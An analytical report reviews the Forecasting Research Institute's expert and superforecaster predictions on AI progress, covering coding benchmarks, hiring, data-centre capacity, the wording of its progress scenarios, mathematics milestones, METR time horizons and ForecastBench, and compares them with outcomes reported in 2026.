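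Models' ratings on the whole benchmark give a rough idea of the change. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page lists GPT-5 at 2,176 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, at 2,887. Under the standard Elo formula, which converts a rating gap into odds, GPT-5 would have a 1% chance of solving a problem rated exactly 3,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro a 34% chance. For a problem rated 3,500, Gemini's chance would drop to 3%. A model with its rating should therefore average well below 34% on the Hard tier, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was somewhat lucky with its 15 problems.

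Systems that get many attempts have achieved much stronger results. Ficek and colleagues adapted Nemotron-3-Ultra, an NVIDIA model, for the 2026 IOI and ran it during the competition under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human. The organisers did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking. The system generated many candidate programs, submitted ten and used the scores to write better ones, repeating this up to the limit of 50 submissions per problem. On the 2025 problems, a more general version of the model averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 with this method.

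A 2026 system that could make repeated submissions would therefore probably exceed 33% on the Hard tier, while the best score from a single attempt is less certain. In either case, the median expert was too cautious about programming contests, and the quarter of superforecasters who expected 60% or more by 2030 seem closer to being right. On the older and easier LiveCodeBench, the scores of leading models have converged. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% on 1 September, and the seventh model was 2.3 points behind.

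### Hiring

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters what share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. Companies usually give beginners simple work, which people often expect AI to take over first. The share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, and had fallen to 7% by the time of the survey. The median expert expects 7.8% in 2040, and the median superforecaster expects 10%.

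The junior share of hires is a poor measure of automation, because it can stay at 7% while junior jobs disappear. A company that cuts its yearly intake from 10,000 people to 1,000, and its junior intake from 700 to 70, still has a junior share of 7%. If AI displaced experienced engineers first, the share would rise. One respondent expected companies to combine outsourced contractors with AI tools and shift their own workforce towards mid-level employees, which would lower the share even if the contractors employed many beginners.

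Some respondents also attributed the low share to the state of the economy rather than to AI. Two forecasters can therefore both predict 7% for 2030, one because they think AI will prevent a recovery and the other for reasons unrelated to AI. Nor does the superforecasters' higher figure for 2040 show that they expect less from AI, since a forecaster can predict a recovery because they think the fall since 2023 was unusual.

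### Value per employee

If AI systems do more of a company's work, the company can grow without hiring. FRI tried to measure this by dividing the total value of the top AI companies by their number of employees, which gave $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert forecast $20 million for the end of 2030, about 41% higher. The ratio would reach that level if the companies' value rose by 41% with the same staff, or if their value stayed the same and they cut 29% of their staff. Readers would need a separate forecast of staff numbers to tell which outcome respondents had in mind.

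In the median forecast, value per employee grows almost 7% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year in the decade after, roughly the return shareholders might hope for in an ordinary industry. Experts may still expect AI to have a substantial effect, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect later. If 2025 prices already reflected the successful automation of research, value per employee could grow slowly even as the automation happened. Value per employee is therefore a better measure of how far results differ from investors' expectations than of how much research has been automated.

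The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would first report valuations of $10 billion or more each, in 2025 dollars. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the 2025 average for the top AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects ten-person companies worth a billion dollars soon, a much less demanding threshold. The median expert gives a 50% chance that at least three companies will meet the institute's criteria by the end of 2032. The median member of the public gives the same chance by the end of 2031, and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. The median forecaster in each group gives a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

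A date in the early 2030s is compatible with an average of only $20 million per employee at the largest companies, since three tiny companies would hardly affect that average. The question also has loopholes. It counts only full-time employees, so a company could rely on dozens of contractors and still qualify. A private company's valuation often comes from the price a few investors paid for a small stake, and they may be betting on the founders' reputation before there is a product. Requiring three companies instead of one makes a fluke less likely, though a period of general enthusiasm could produce three at once.

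### Data centres

Automated researchers would still need computing power. FRI asked for forecasts of the worldwide capacity of hyperscale data centres, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) defines as having a capacity of at least 100 megawatts. One such centre uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The median expert forecast 92 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster 86 and the public 83. The difference between experts and superforecasters is not statistically significant, and all three forecasts are within the IEA's projection of 62 to 108 GW.

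Capacity in gigawatts is a loose measure of the computing power available for AI, because data centres also run ordinary cloud services and newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Growth from 36 to 92 GW is about 17% a year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown at least fourfold a year. Fourfold annual growth from 2024 to 2030 would multiply training compute by about 4,000. The extra capacity would supply a factor of 2.6, and the remaining factor of roughly 1,600 would have to come from better chips, longer training runs and a larger share of the world's capacity for each run. If respondents are right about data centres, it will be hard to keep training compute growing at its old pace, and a threefold acceleration would depend even more on algorithms.

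Industry forecasts have risen sharply since the survey. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts installed capacity in the United States alone at 118 GW in 2030, 52% more than the figure of about 78 GW that the company forecast in December 2025, when LEAP's respondents were still answering. The forecast rose mainly because developers have announced another 101 GW of US projects. If LEAP's experts had raised their forecast by the same proportion, it would now be 140 GW, well above the top of the IEA's range.

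The figures aren't directly comparable, because BloombergNEF counts American data centres of every size and FRI asked about large ones worldwide. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, which also counts all sizes, expects about 200 GW worldwide by 2030, with around half in the Americas if their share stays the same. BloombergNEF now expects more than that from the United States alone. The experts' agreement with the superforecasters is less reassuring when two professional forecasters differ this much on a quantity that depends on construction already under way.

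Announced projects may also never get built, or may have to wait for electricity. S&P Global's *Data center power demand to more than double by 2030* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have contracted 135 GW of clean energy capacity, 70% of it in the past two years. Solar and wind farms produce their full capacity only part of the time, so those contracts would meet far less than 135 GW of continuous demand. Still, the companies' spending commitments suggest they expect growth to continue, and an outcome above 92 GW now looks more likely than one below.

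### Bubble or real gains

Respondents who gave similar numbers for Wave 4 often disagreed about the reasons. Some attributed the high valuations and rapid construction to a bubble. Others expected better AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to let companies increase their revenue dramatically without hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report how many held each view, but the forecasts for value per employee in 2026 are consistent with both. The median expert sees a 25% chance that it will be $13 million or less, a fall of at least 8%, and a 25% chance that it will be $21 million or more, a rise of at least 48%. The $21 million figure is higher than the panel's central forecast for 2030.

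If a bubble burst, Wave 4's measures would change at different times. Valuations could collapse within weeks, while data-centre capacity would keep growing for a year or more as companies finished projects already under way. BloombergNEF's larger forecast is therefore weak evidence against a bubble, since developers announce the most projects when investors are most optimistic. Rising valuations are also weak evidence, because sceptics already argue that valuations are too high.

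Revenue per employee would separate the two views better, since it depends on how much customers pay for what each employee produces. When it announced GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user says AI saves 40 to 60 minutes a day. If that is accurate, customers have a reason to keep paying. But the figure comes from users' own estimates, published by the company that sells the product, and an hour saved raises a customer's income only if someone puts it to profitable use. A company can also raise revenue per employee by moving work to contractors, a weakness this measure shares with the hiring question.

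## Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

In Wave 1 of LEAP, FRI asked respondents what they expected AI as a whole to be able to do at the end of 2030. It gave them three descriptions of the technology at that date and asked them to divide 100% among the three.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months and create, for example, bespoke cancer cures |
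| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Creative work | Decent short stories, and a song as good as a record label's current releases | Novels that a publisher would release after ordinary editing, and a song with hit potential | A novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and a film based on it |
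| Agency | Well-defined assistant tasks of up to an hour, and bookings for a family holiday | Projects lasting several days, with suppliers and budgets to manage | Running a publishing company or film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Robotics | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots unload dishwashers in any US home as fast as most people, and robotaxis go wherever human drivers can | Robots do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, and robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

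All three scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A robotaxi that could drive anywhere would count even if regulators kept it off the roads. An ability counts once some system has it, is about as reliable as a suitable professional, and costs no more to run than that professional's pay in 2025. A respondent could therefore think rapid progress likely and still expect most offices in 2030 to look much as they do now.

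The scenarios are unevenly spaced. AI can handle one-day software jobs in the slow scenario and five-day jobs in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelancer and can run a film studio, and no scenario covers the wide range between moderate and rapid. Progress could also differ by field, with AI outperforming every programmer while robots still struggle in kitchens. FRI told respondents to choose the best overall match but did not say how much each field should count, so two people who agreed on every fact about AI in 2030 could choose different scenarios.

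### The answers

Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. They cited the 23% as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

FRI asked the panel about the scenarios again between 9 February and 2 March 2026, in a survey wave on the economic effects of AI. The median expert gave the rapid scenario 20%, but a quarter of the experts gave it 10% or less and another quarter gave it 30% or more. The median superforecaster gave it 15% and the median member of the public 20%. All three groups thought the moderate scenario most likely, with medians of 49% to 54%. Forecasts of rapid progress varied more among the experts than between the three groups' medians.

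### A share of the panel or a probability

The first version of the LEAP report presented the Wave 1 figures as probabilities, so an average expert who "gave 23%" to the rapid scenario appeared to think it 23% likely. But FRI had asked respondents "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, which is a forecast of how a vote will split. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the mismatch within days of the report's release in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In December, titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same site, took the argument further.

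Suppose a respondent is 60% sure that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" and otherwise expects 5% to choose it. Her best answer is 56%, because 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56. Another respondent is certain that exactly 30% will choose "rapid" and answers 30%. He thinks "rapid" can't win a majority or even come first, since the other two scenarios would share 70% of the votes and one of them would get at least 35%. If FRI reported his answer as a probability, it would be giving a 30% chance to something he considers impossible. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, in which readers can't tell from a predicted 55% of the vote how likely a candidate is to win.

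What the 23% means therefore depends on how respondents expected the panel to vote. If they expected every panelist to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and nobody to choose it otherwise, 23% is also their average probability of rapid progress. If they expected 90% to choose it after rapid progress and 10% to choose it otherwise, their average probability was 16%. If they expected 20% rather than 10% to choose it otherwise, their average probability was 4%. It could also have been higher than 23%, for example 38% if they expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and nobody to choose it otherwise.

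The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, FRI scores this question by squared error, which rewards a respondent for giving the mean of the outcomes she expects. Absolute error would instead reward her for giving the median. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her best answer would be 36% under squared error but 20% under absolute error.

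The scoring rule also resolves a puzzle that Bouchard raised about forecasting what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. They will almost all agree, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Under squared error, someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 51%. Bouchard argued that this person should answer 100%, and that someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%, which is right under absolute error. Under squared error, asking about a panel's vote can therefore reveal a forecaster's probability if the panel will agree about what happened. LEAP's panelists are much less likely to agree, because they will have to weigh research, software, creative work, agency and robotics against one another.

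Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, has admitted that he misunderstood it, and titotal doubts that he was the only one. If many respondents gave the chance of each scenario instead, the report's original wording was closer to what they meant than the question was. The answers from February 2026 fit this explanation, since FRI seems to have asked for a probability that time and the median expert still gave the rapid scenario 20%. However, the experts may also have changed their minds in between.

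### FRI's reply

FRI revised the report by early December. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the rapid scenario best matches the world.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the question. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but FRI can count the panel's votes and reward those who predicted them accurately. He also argued that the question separates respondents' opinions from their forecasts. For example, a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of his colleagues' votes, even though his own view of the world in 2030 would be uninformative.

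titotal replied that one question can't separate the two. Two respondents might both answer 50%, one because he thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects the panel to recognise it, the other because she expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens. titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding questions about the panel's vote that FRI can score. This is the better design. FRI's need for a scoreable question is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it isn't a reason to leave out the question that most readers care about.

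Karger also objected to calling the error important, because the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism concerns one question out of 18, but the question was one of only a few about AI progress in general, and FRI had cited it twice when introducing the survey.

After the correction, the 23% is still a useful rough indication that the experts considered rapid progress a serious possibility, but they rated the moderate scenario most likely in both waves. The Wave 1 figure can't show whether the average expert thought rapid progress was 15% or 25% likely, so comparisons that depend on a difference of that size have little support.

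### Is the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard originally objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and none of the three describes a world in which AI hardly improves after 2025. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was close to artificial general intelligence and put the chance of AI having such abilities by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Murphy and colleagues had described the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels.

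The truth lies between these descriptions and depends on the field. For software, the slow scenario was close when respondents answered. METR estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes with about a 50% success rate, which is less than two doublings short of eight hours. METR's tasks are more self-contained than many freelance jobs, but a one-in-a-thousand chance almost rules out continued progress. The scenario falls short of artificial general intelligence, because its assistants handle only well-defined tasks of up to an hour and its novels need heavy rewriting.

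Bouchard has a stronger case on robots. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard cited two predictions: mid-2032 for a reliable, general household robot, from the forecasting site Metaculus, and about 2035 for humanoid robots that do chores, from Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism. The slow scenario requires less capable robots, which are slower than people, need a consistent environment and sometimes ask for help. Still, in 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that even these would be working in homes by 2030.

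One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario, so a respondent who expects no progress at all should still choose "slow" as the closest option. The author added that other Wave 1 questions cover a wider range of outcomes, and that some respondents had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Some people at FRI also find the scenario questions much less convincing than the rest of the survey.

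The reply shows that a sceptic can answer the question, but it also means that the 28% for "slow" includes every future in which AI falls short of the slow scenario. The 28% is therefore not a forecast that the abilities in that scenario will exist. The other 72% doesn't show how confident experts are that AI will get at least that far, because an expert who thinks stagnation 20% likely and one who thinks it nearly impossible could give identical answers.

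The options offered may also have influenced the answers. Respondents may assume that a survey's middle option describes the normal course of events, especially when they have no firm opinion. If so, a list running from stagnation to FRI's moderate scenario might have produced lower forecasts. Bouchard pointed to two earlier surveys in which wording had greatly changed the answers. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to match humans moved by 69 years when the question referred to occupations instead of tasks. In FRI's own 2023 study, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events.

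The report's author objected that the extinction study shows a different problem, the difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities. This is fair, because most of the scenario forecasts are between 10% and 60%, a range people find easier to judge. Neither example shows that FRI's list raised the forecasts. To test that, FRI would have to split a panel at random and include a stagnation scenario in only one half's list. The author said LEAP includes tests of how wording affects answers but had not yet published the results.

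### The economic survey

The second set of scenario forecasts comes from a survey that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. To study how the US economy would develop under each scenario, they first asked respondents which one was likely. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121: 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 researchers on AI policy. Another 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part. The survey took eight hours on average, which probably put off people with little interest in AI.

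The slow scenario is word for word the same as in Wave 1 and the other two cover the same abilities, but the question is different. Respondents imagined a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The instructions told them to allow for uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the panelists. Someone certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" should now answer 0%. The survey began a month before the dispute over LEAP, so FRI's researchers were already using the clearer wording when they published the 23% figure as a chance.

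| Group | Slow (mean) | Moderate (mean) | Rapid (mean) | Rapid (median) | Rapid (median, LEAP, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 38% | 46% | 16% | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 19% | 20% |

In a summary of the same name, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) adds together the probabilities of the moderate and rapid scenarios. The combined probability is 61% for economists, 62% for AI experts, 55% for superforecasters and 59% for the public. The institute concludes that respondents expect significant progress by 2030. This is true on average, but individuals disagreed widely. A quarter of the economists put the chance of the slow scenario at 17% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more.

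The economists' 14% for rapid progress looks much lower than the 23% from Wave 1, but the change in wording alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose that, whatever happens, 70% of a panel will choose the scenario that fits best and 15% will choose each of the others. A respondent with the economists' average probabilities would then predict vote shares of 36% for slow, 41% for moderate and 23% for rapid. The 23% matches Wave 1, but the average LEAP expert gave 28% to slow and 49% to moderate. If the wording were the only difference, those two shares would be much closer to 36% and 41%.

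Karger and colleagues compared their results with the LEAP wave of February 2026, which used a shortened version of their questionnaire. Although the wording was apparently the same, the median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice as much as the median economist in their survey. LEAP's AI experts and superforecasters also gave it more. The panels' different mixes of professions can't explain a gap among economists alone. Karger and colleagues suggest that the choice of respondents could matter, or the timing, since most of the LEAP answers came later.

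The public's median forecasts were almost the same in both surveys, but they should have risen if AI news over the winter had raised everyone's expectations. This suggests a difference between the people on the two panels, although the public may follow AI news less closely. LEAP's experts had agreed to answer questions about AI every month, and such people may expect more from the technology than economists who agreed to a single survey.

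The two surveys are also not fully independent, because the economic survey's question included preliminary results from LEAP's Wave 1. In those results, the average expert expected 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. Economists gave the moderate scenario an average of 47%. They may have started from the LEAP figures and adjusted them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than if they had not seen those figures. They put the rapid scenario eight points lower than the LEAP figure, and their doubts about it may have been stronger than their answers suggest.

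Confusion over vote shares doesn't affect the conditional forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in Wave 9, such as those of cybercrime losses, but it's still unclear what respondents count as slow progress. A respondent who pictures AI stalling at its present level will probably expect a larger difference between slow and rapid progress than one who pictures the household robots and day-long programming jobs in the institute's description of slow progress.

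## Forecast dates for hard mathematics, day-long tasks and general AI

FRI also asks the LEAP panel questions about single milestones, which are easier to settle than questions about AI as a whole. It asked two about mathematics in 2025, one about forecasting in the winter of 2025–26, and three about long tasks and general AI in April and May 2026. All the answers therefore predate the mathematical results that AI companies have announced since September 2026.

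| Milestone | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, by 2030 | 75% | – | 50% |
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20.4% | 20.5% | Similar |
| Longest software task at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First AI with 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
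| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Most panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, similar to those a doctoral student might spend several days on. Epoch AI sorts them into four tiers, and LEAP asked only about Tiers 1–3, leaving out the much harder Tier 4. The best score on Tiers 1–3 was 19% when respondents answered. The median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%.

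Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expected AI to saturate the benchmark, meaning that their central forecast for 2030 was a score of at least 90%. Each expert who answered exactly 90% counted as half a person. An expert with a central forecast of 80% would not be included in the 23%, even if they gave a one-in-four chance to a score above 90%.

In LEAP's second wave, several respondents argued that research mathematics was still far out of reach because AI solved fewer than 10% of the Tier 4 problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. A model that can solve nearly all of the hardest problems will almost certainly score above 75% on the easier ones, so the median expert's forecast for 2030 has probably come true about four years early. The 23% who expected saturation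 look closest to being right. However, Epoch AI has corrected the problems since the panel answered, so the new scores and the old forecasts may refer to slightly different tests.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

Unlike benchmark problems, whose answers are already known, the seven Millennium Prize Problems were unsolved when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time LEAP asked about them. FRI counts a problem as solved once the institute accepts the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and the two-year wait behind Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027. Reynolds learned in his interview that AI has "substantially assisted" if five specialists would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

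The median expert forecast 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. This was among the LEAP questions on which the experts disagreed most. For 2030, a quarter of them gave 10% or less and another quarter gave 50% or more. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%, and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

According to LEAP's analysis of the rationales, respondents with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. Respondents with low forecasts argued that such problems need new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques, and some thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. Many also pointed to the two-year rule and to how slowly human mathematicians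 have solved such problems. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, mostly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it does not, because its speed can "blow up" to infinity in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In the proof, an outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem statement allows such a force in proofs of blow-up.

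OpenAI published the proof both as an ordinary paper and as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step of an argument follows from the earlier ones. The two versions do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found, for example, that the code for one lemma does not faithfully express the paper's argument. The code often sets stricter conditions than the paper on how fast certain functions may change. As a simplified example, if a paper claimed that a rule holds for every number above 2 and the code proved it only for numbers above 10, the code could be correct even if the rule failed for 7.

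The mismatch leaves the paper unverified, but it probably doesn't cast doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen himself thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled" and called its process "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

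Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI's system had drawn on drafts that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had kept in an OpenAI coding tool. OpenAI denies it. The dispute matters little for LEAP's purposes because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI. On 20 November they posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force, but nobody else could fully check it because they had not yet released numerical data that one key step depends on.

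On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of another of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He wrote it with Anthropic's Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean checks only that the code proves the statement in the file, so someone must also confirm that this statement is the real conjecture. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that no outsider had yet done so, but the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its shared library of mathematics had examined both the statement and the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their certificate that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. The two groups ran several independent checkers, two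 of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument. The evidence for this proof is stronger than for the Navier–Stokes paper, although Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand his Riemann proof.

Neither proof settles LEAP's question. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, because the two-year wait cannot end in time. For the 2030 answer to be yes, a qualifying outlet would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and mathematicians would have to accept it promptly. The only earlier award, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication. The institute has not decided whether to award the prize for the Riemann proof, and its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even so, 20% for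 2030 now looks too low, and 60% for 2040 much too low.

The scoring will not reflect who understood AI best. A respondent who gave 50% for 2027 because she expected AI to solve a problem by then will get a Brier score of 0.25. Mayland, who gave 2% because of how he expected the institute to act, will get a nearly perfect 0.0004, though her forecast about AI was also sensible.

The results count against the view that current methods can't produce original mathematics. Hassabis's admirers correctly predicted which problem would be solved but not which company would solve it, and the solution arrived about 20 months after his statement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and in October released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on many of them. Nearly all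 came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Some may contain errors, since OpenAI has translated many but not all of the proofs into Lean.

### Tasks that take a person a day

Mathematical proofs test how hard a problem an AI system can solve, and METR's time horizon measures how long a task it can complete reliably. METR gives AI systems software tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures each task's length by the time those people took. It then fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

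In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute told respondents that the longest 80% horizon so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast of 3 hours. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were only 20 to 25 minutes higher, with more than seven months of the year left.

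The experts' forecast for 8-hour tasks is harder to explain. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December takes 1.2 doublings, at about seven months each. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but the median expert put that milestone in 2030, three to four years later. Each doubling would then have to take between two and a half and three and a quarter years. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 implies a much smaller slowdown, to 10 to 20 months per doubling. If progress continued from Mythos Preview's result at seven months per doubling, AI would reach 8 hours in early 2027.

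Some experts may expect progress to slow that sharply, for instance because chips or money run short. Others may have quickly answered the question about 2026 by extending the trend, then guessed separately at a date for a milestone that sounded distant. The medians are consistent with both explanations.

A third possibility is that respondents allowed extra time for the difficulty of measurement. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. It put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, which is at least five times the model's 80% horizon. At a ratio of five, a model that could do 8-hour tasks 80% of the time would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, far beyond what METR can now measure. To show that a model had reached the milestone, METR would need many much longer tasks, with human completion times for comparison, and those are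 expensive to collect. A careful respondent might add a year or so for this, but hardly three years.

### Forecasting

One milestone is AI outscoring superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by FRI. It uses dataset questions, which a computer writes about published figures such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. In Wave 5, the superforecasters themselves gave the earliest median date for this milestone, 2028, although many respondents thought it would mean little. Good Judgment pointed out that FRI's full report included this caveat but the summary left it out.

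At the time, the superforecasters were still well ahead. Good Judgment cited error scores on market questions of 0.40 for them and 0.59 for the nearest AI entrant. Five months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

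"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one FRI measured would still arise 41% of the time. The figure is about 15% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so those could well be somewhat worse than the superforecasters. FRI considers parity more likely than an AI lead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. The best model had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and AI was improving by an estimated 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in 15 months. The superforecasters' median date for a clear AI win was about two years later than this projection, and the experts' was about four years later. A forecaster could expect parity in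 2026 and still give a later date for a clear win.

In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment again complained that the human score was old. It added that the superforecasters behind the score had worked mostly alone and done little updating of their forecasts, while research on forecasting tournaments shows that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems now answer different questions from those the superforecasters answered, so FRI has to adjust statistically for the difference in difficulty. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, also depend as much on data as on judgement.

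Its more serious objection is that an AI system can copy the market price. FRI shows entrants the current price for market questions, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the price will be as accurate as the market without any skill of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares entrants with the prices they saw. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 25 of 500 entrants only as good as the price would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. The superforecasters' median did not beat the price either, so the market questions can't show that AI has good judgement or that the superforecasters had better judgement.

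Other contests with newer human forecasts support FRI's result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a series in which Metaculus matches its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, though individual professionals still took the top four places in that season's ranking.

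Bots have also begun to win open tournaments. On 5 September, a bot won Metaculus's summer cup, the first time an AI had done so. In July, the site's users had given this a 15% chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Other bots came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who finishes first. The bots' improvement persuaded some sceptics, including the forecasting writer Robert de Neufville, who works with a company that builds such bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges AI to be close to the best humans on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had thought it could not compete with them.

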